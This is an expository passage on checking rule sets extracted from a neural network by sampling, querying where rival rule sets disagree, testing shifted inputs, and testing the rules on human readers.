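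People can also predict well for the wrong reasons. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict what a simulated AI would do from highlighted parts of a graph. Some predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

When prediction is the only aim, there seems to be good reason to use rules learned from outputs. If the block network will only ever receive pictures taken from the side, an auditor who wants to know which scenes it accepts can ignore how it does so. But this holds only for the kinds of input the auditor has tested. Someone who plans to retrain the network or use it under new conditions has more reason to care about the mechanism, since two networks that agree now may respond differently to the change.

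### Checking a rule set

An investigator can find many of these problems by running the learner and the network a few more times.

1. Run the learner several times with the examples in different orders, so that it starts from different seeds. Keep every rule set that is about as short and as faithful as the best one. Getting the same rules each time shows that they don't depend on the order, but all the runs could still share a flaw, such as a missing predicate.
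2. Query the network on fresh inputs from the distribution that the rules are meant to describe. If 300 random queries produce no disagreements, the investigator can be about 95% confident that fidelity is above 99%. A rule that always gives the commonest output provides a baseline.
3. Look for inputs on which the rival rule sets disagree, and query the network on those.
4. Query inputs that differ from the original ones in a known way, such as taller stacks, new colours or another camera angle. Report these results separately, because an average would hide a failure on one kind of input.

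The third step saves a lot of queries. Suppose rule sets A and B disagree on a share d of inputs, and the network agrees with A on a share q of those. If there are only two possible outputs, the network must agree with B on the rest, so

fidelity of A − fidelity of B = d(2q − 1)

If d is 4% and q is 75%, A's fidelity is two percentage points higher. Finding 40 disagreements by random sampling would take about 1,000 queries to the network. An investigator who first runs both rule sets on unlabelled scenes needs to query the network only on the 40 where they differ. Those 40 scenes should be typical of the disagreements in the intended distribution, and the investigator needs a separate random sample to measure the better rule set's fidelity.

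When there are many rival rules, the best query is one that splits them evenly. Ai and colleagues tried to teach this strategy with circuits. If one of 16 rules is exactly right, four even splits are enough to find it. If all of them are approximate, a single mismatch shouldn't rule one out, and it is safer to keep a running score for each rule.

Sampling can't prove that a rule set is right everywhere, and proof is often impractical. Wurm shows that checking whether a set of rules contradicts itself, or gives an output for every input, is at least as hard as checking whether a single rule holds. Progol's rules for the block network need neither check, because they only conclude "accept" and any scene they don't cover counts as rejected.

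If the rules are meant for people, the investigator should also test them on people. One group should see the rules and another only examples of the network's outputs, as in the 2018 experiment. The questions should include inputs that the network gets wrong, because anyone who knows the right answers can predict an accurate network's outputs without reading the rules. Language models are a risky replacement for human readers because they can bypass the explanation and solve the task directly, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes.
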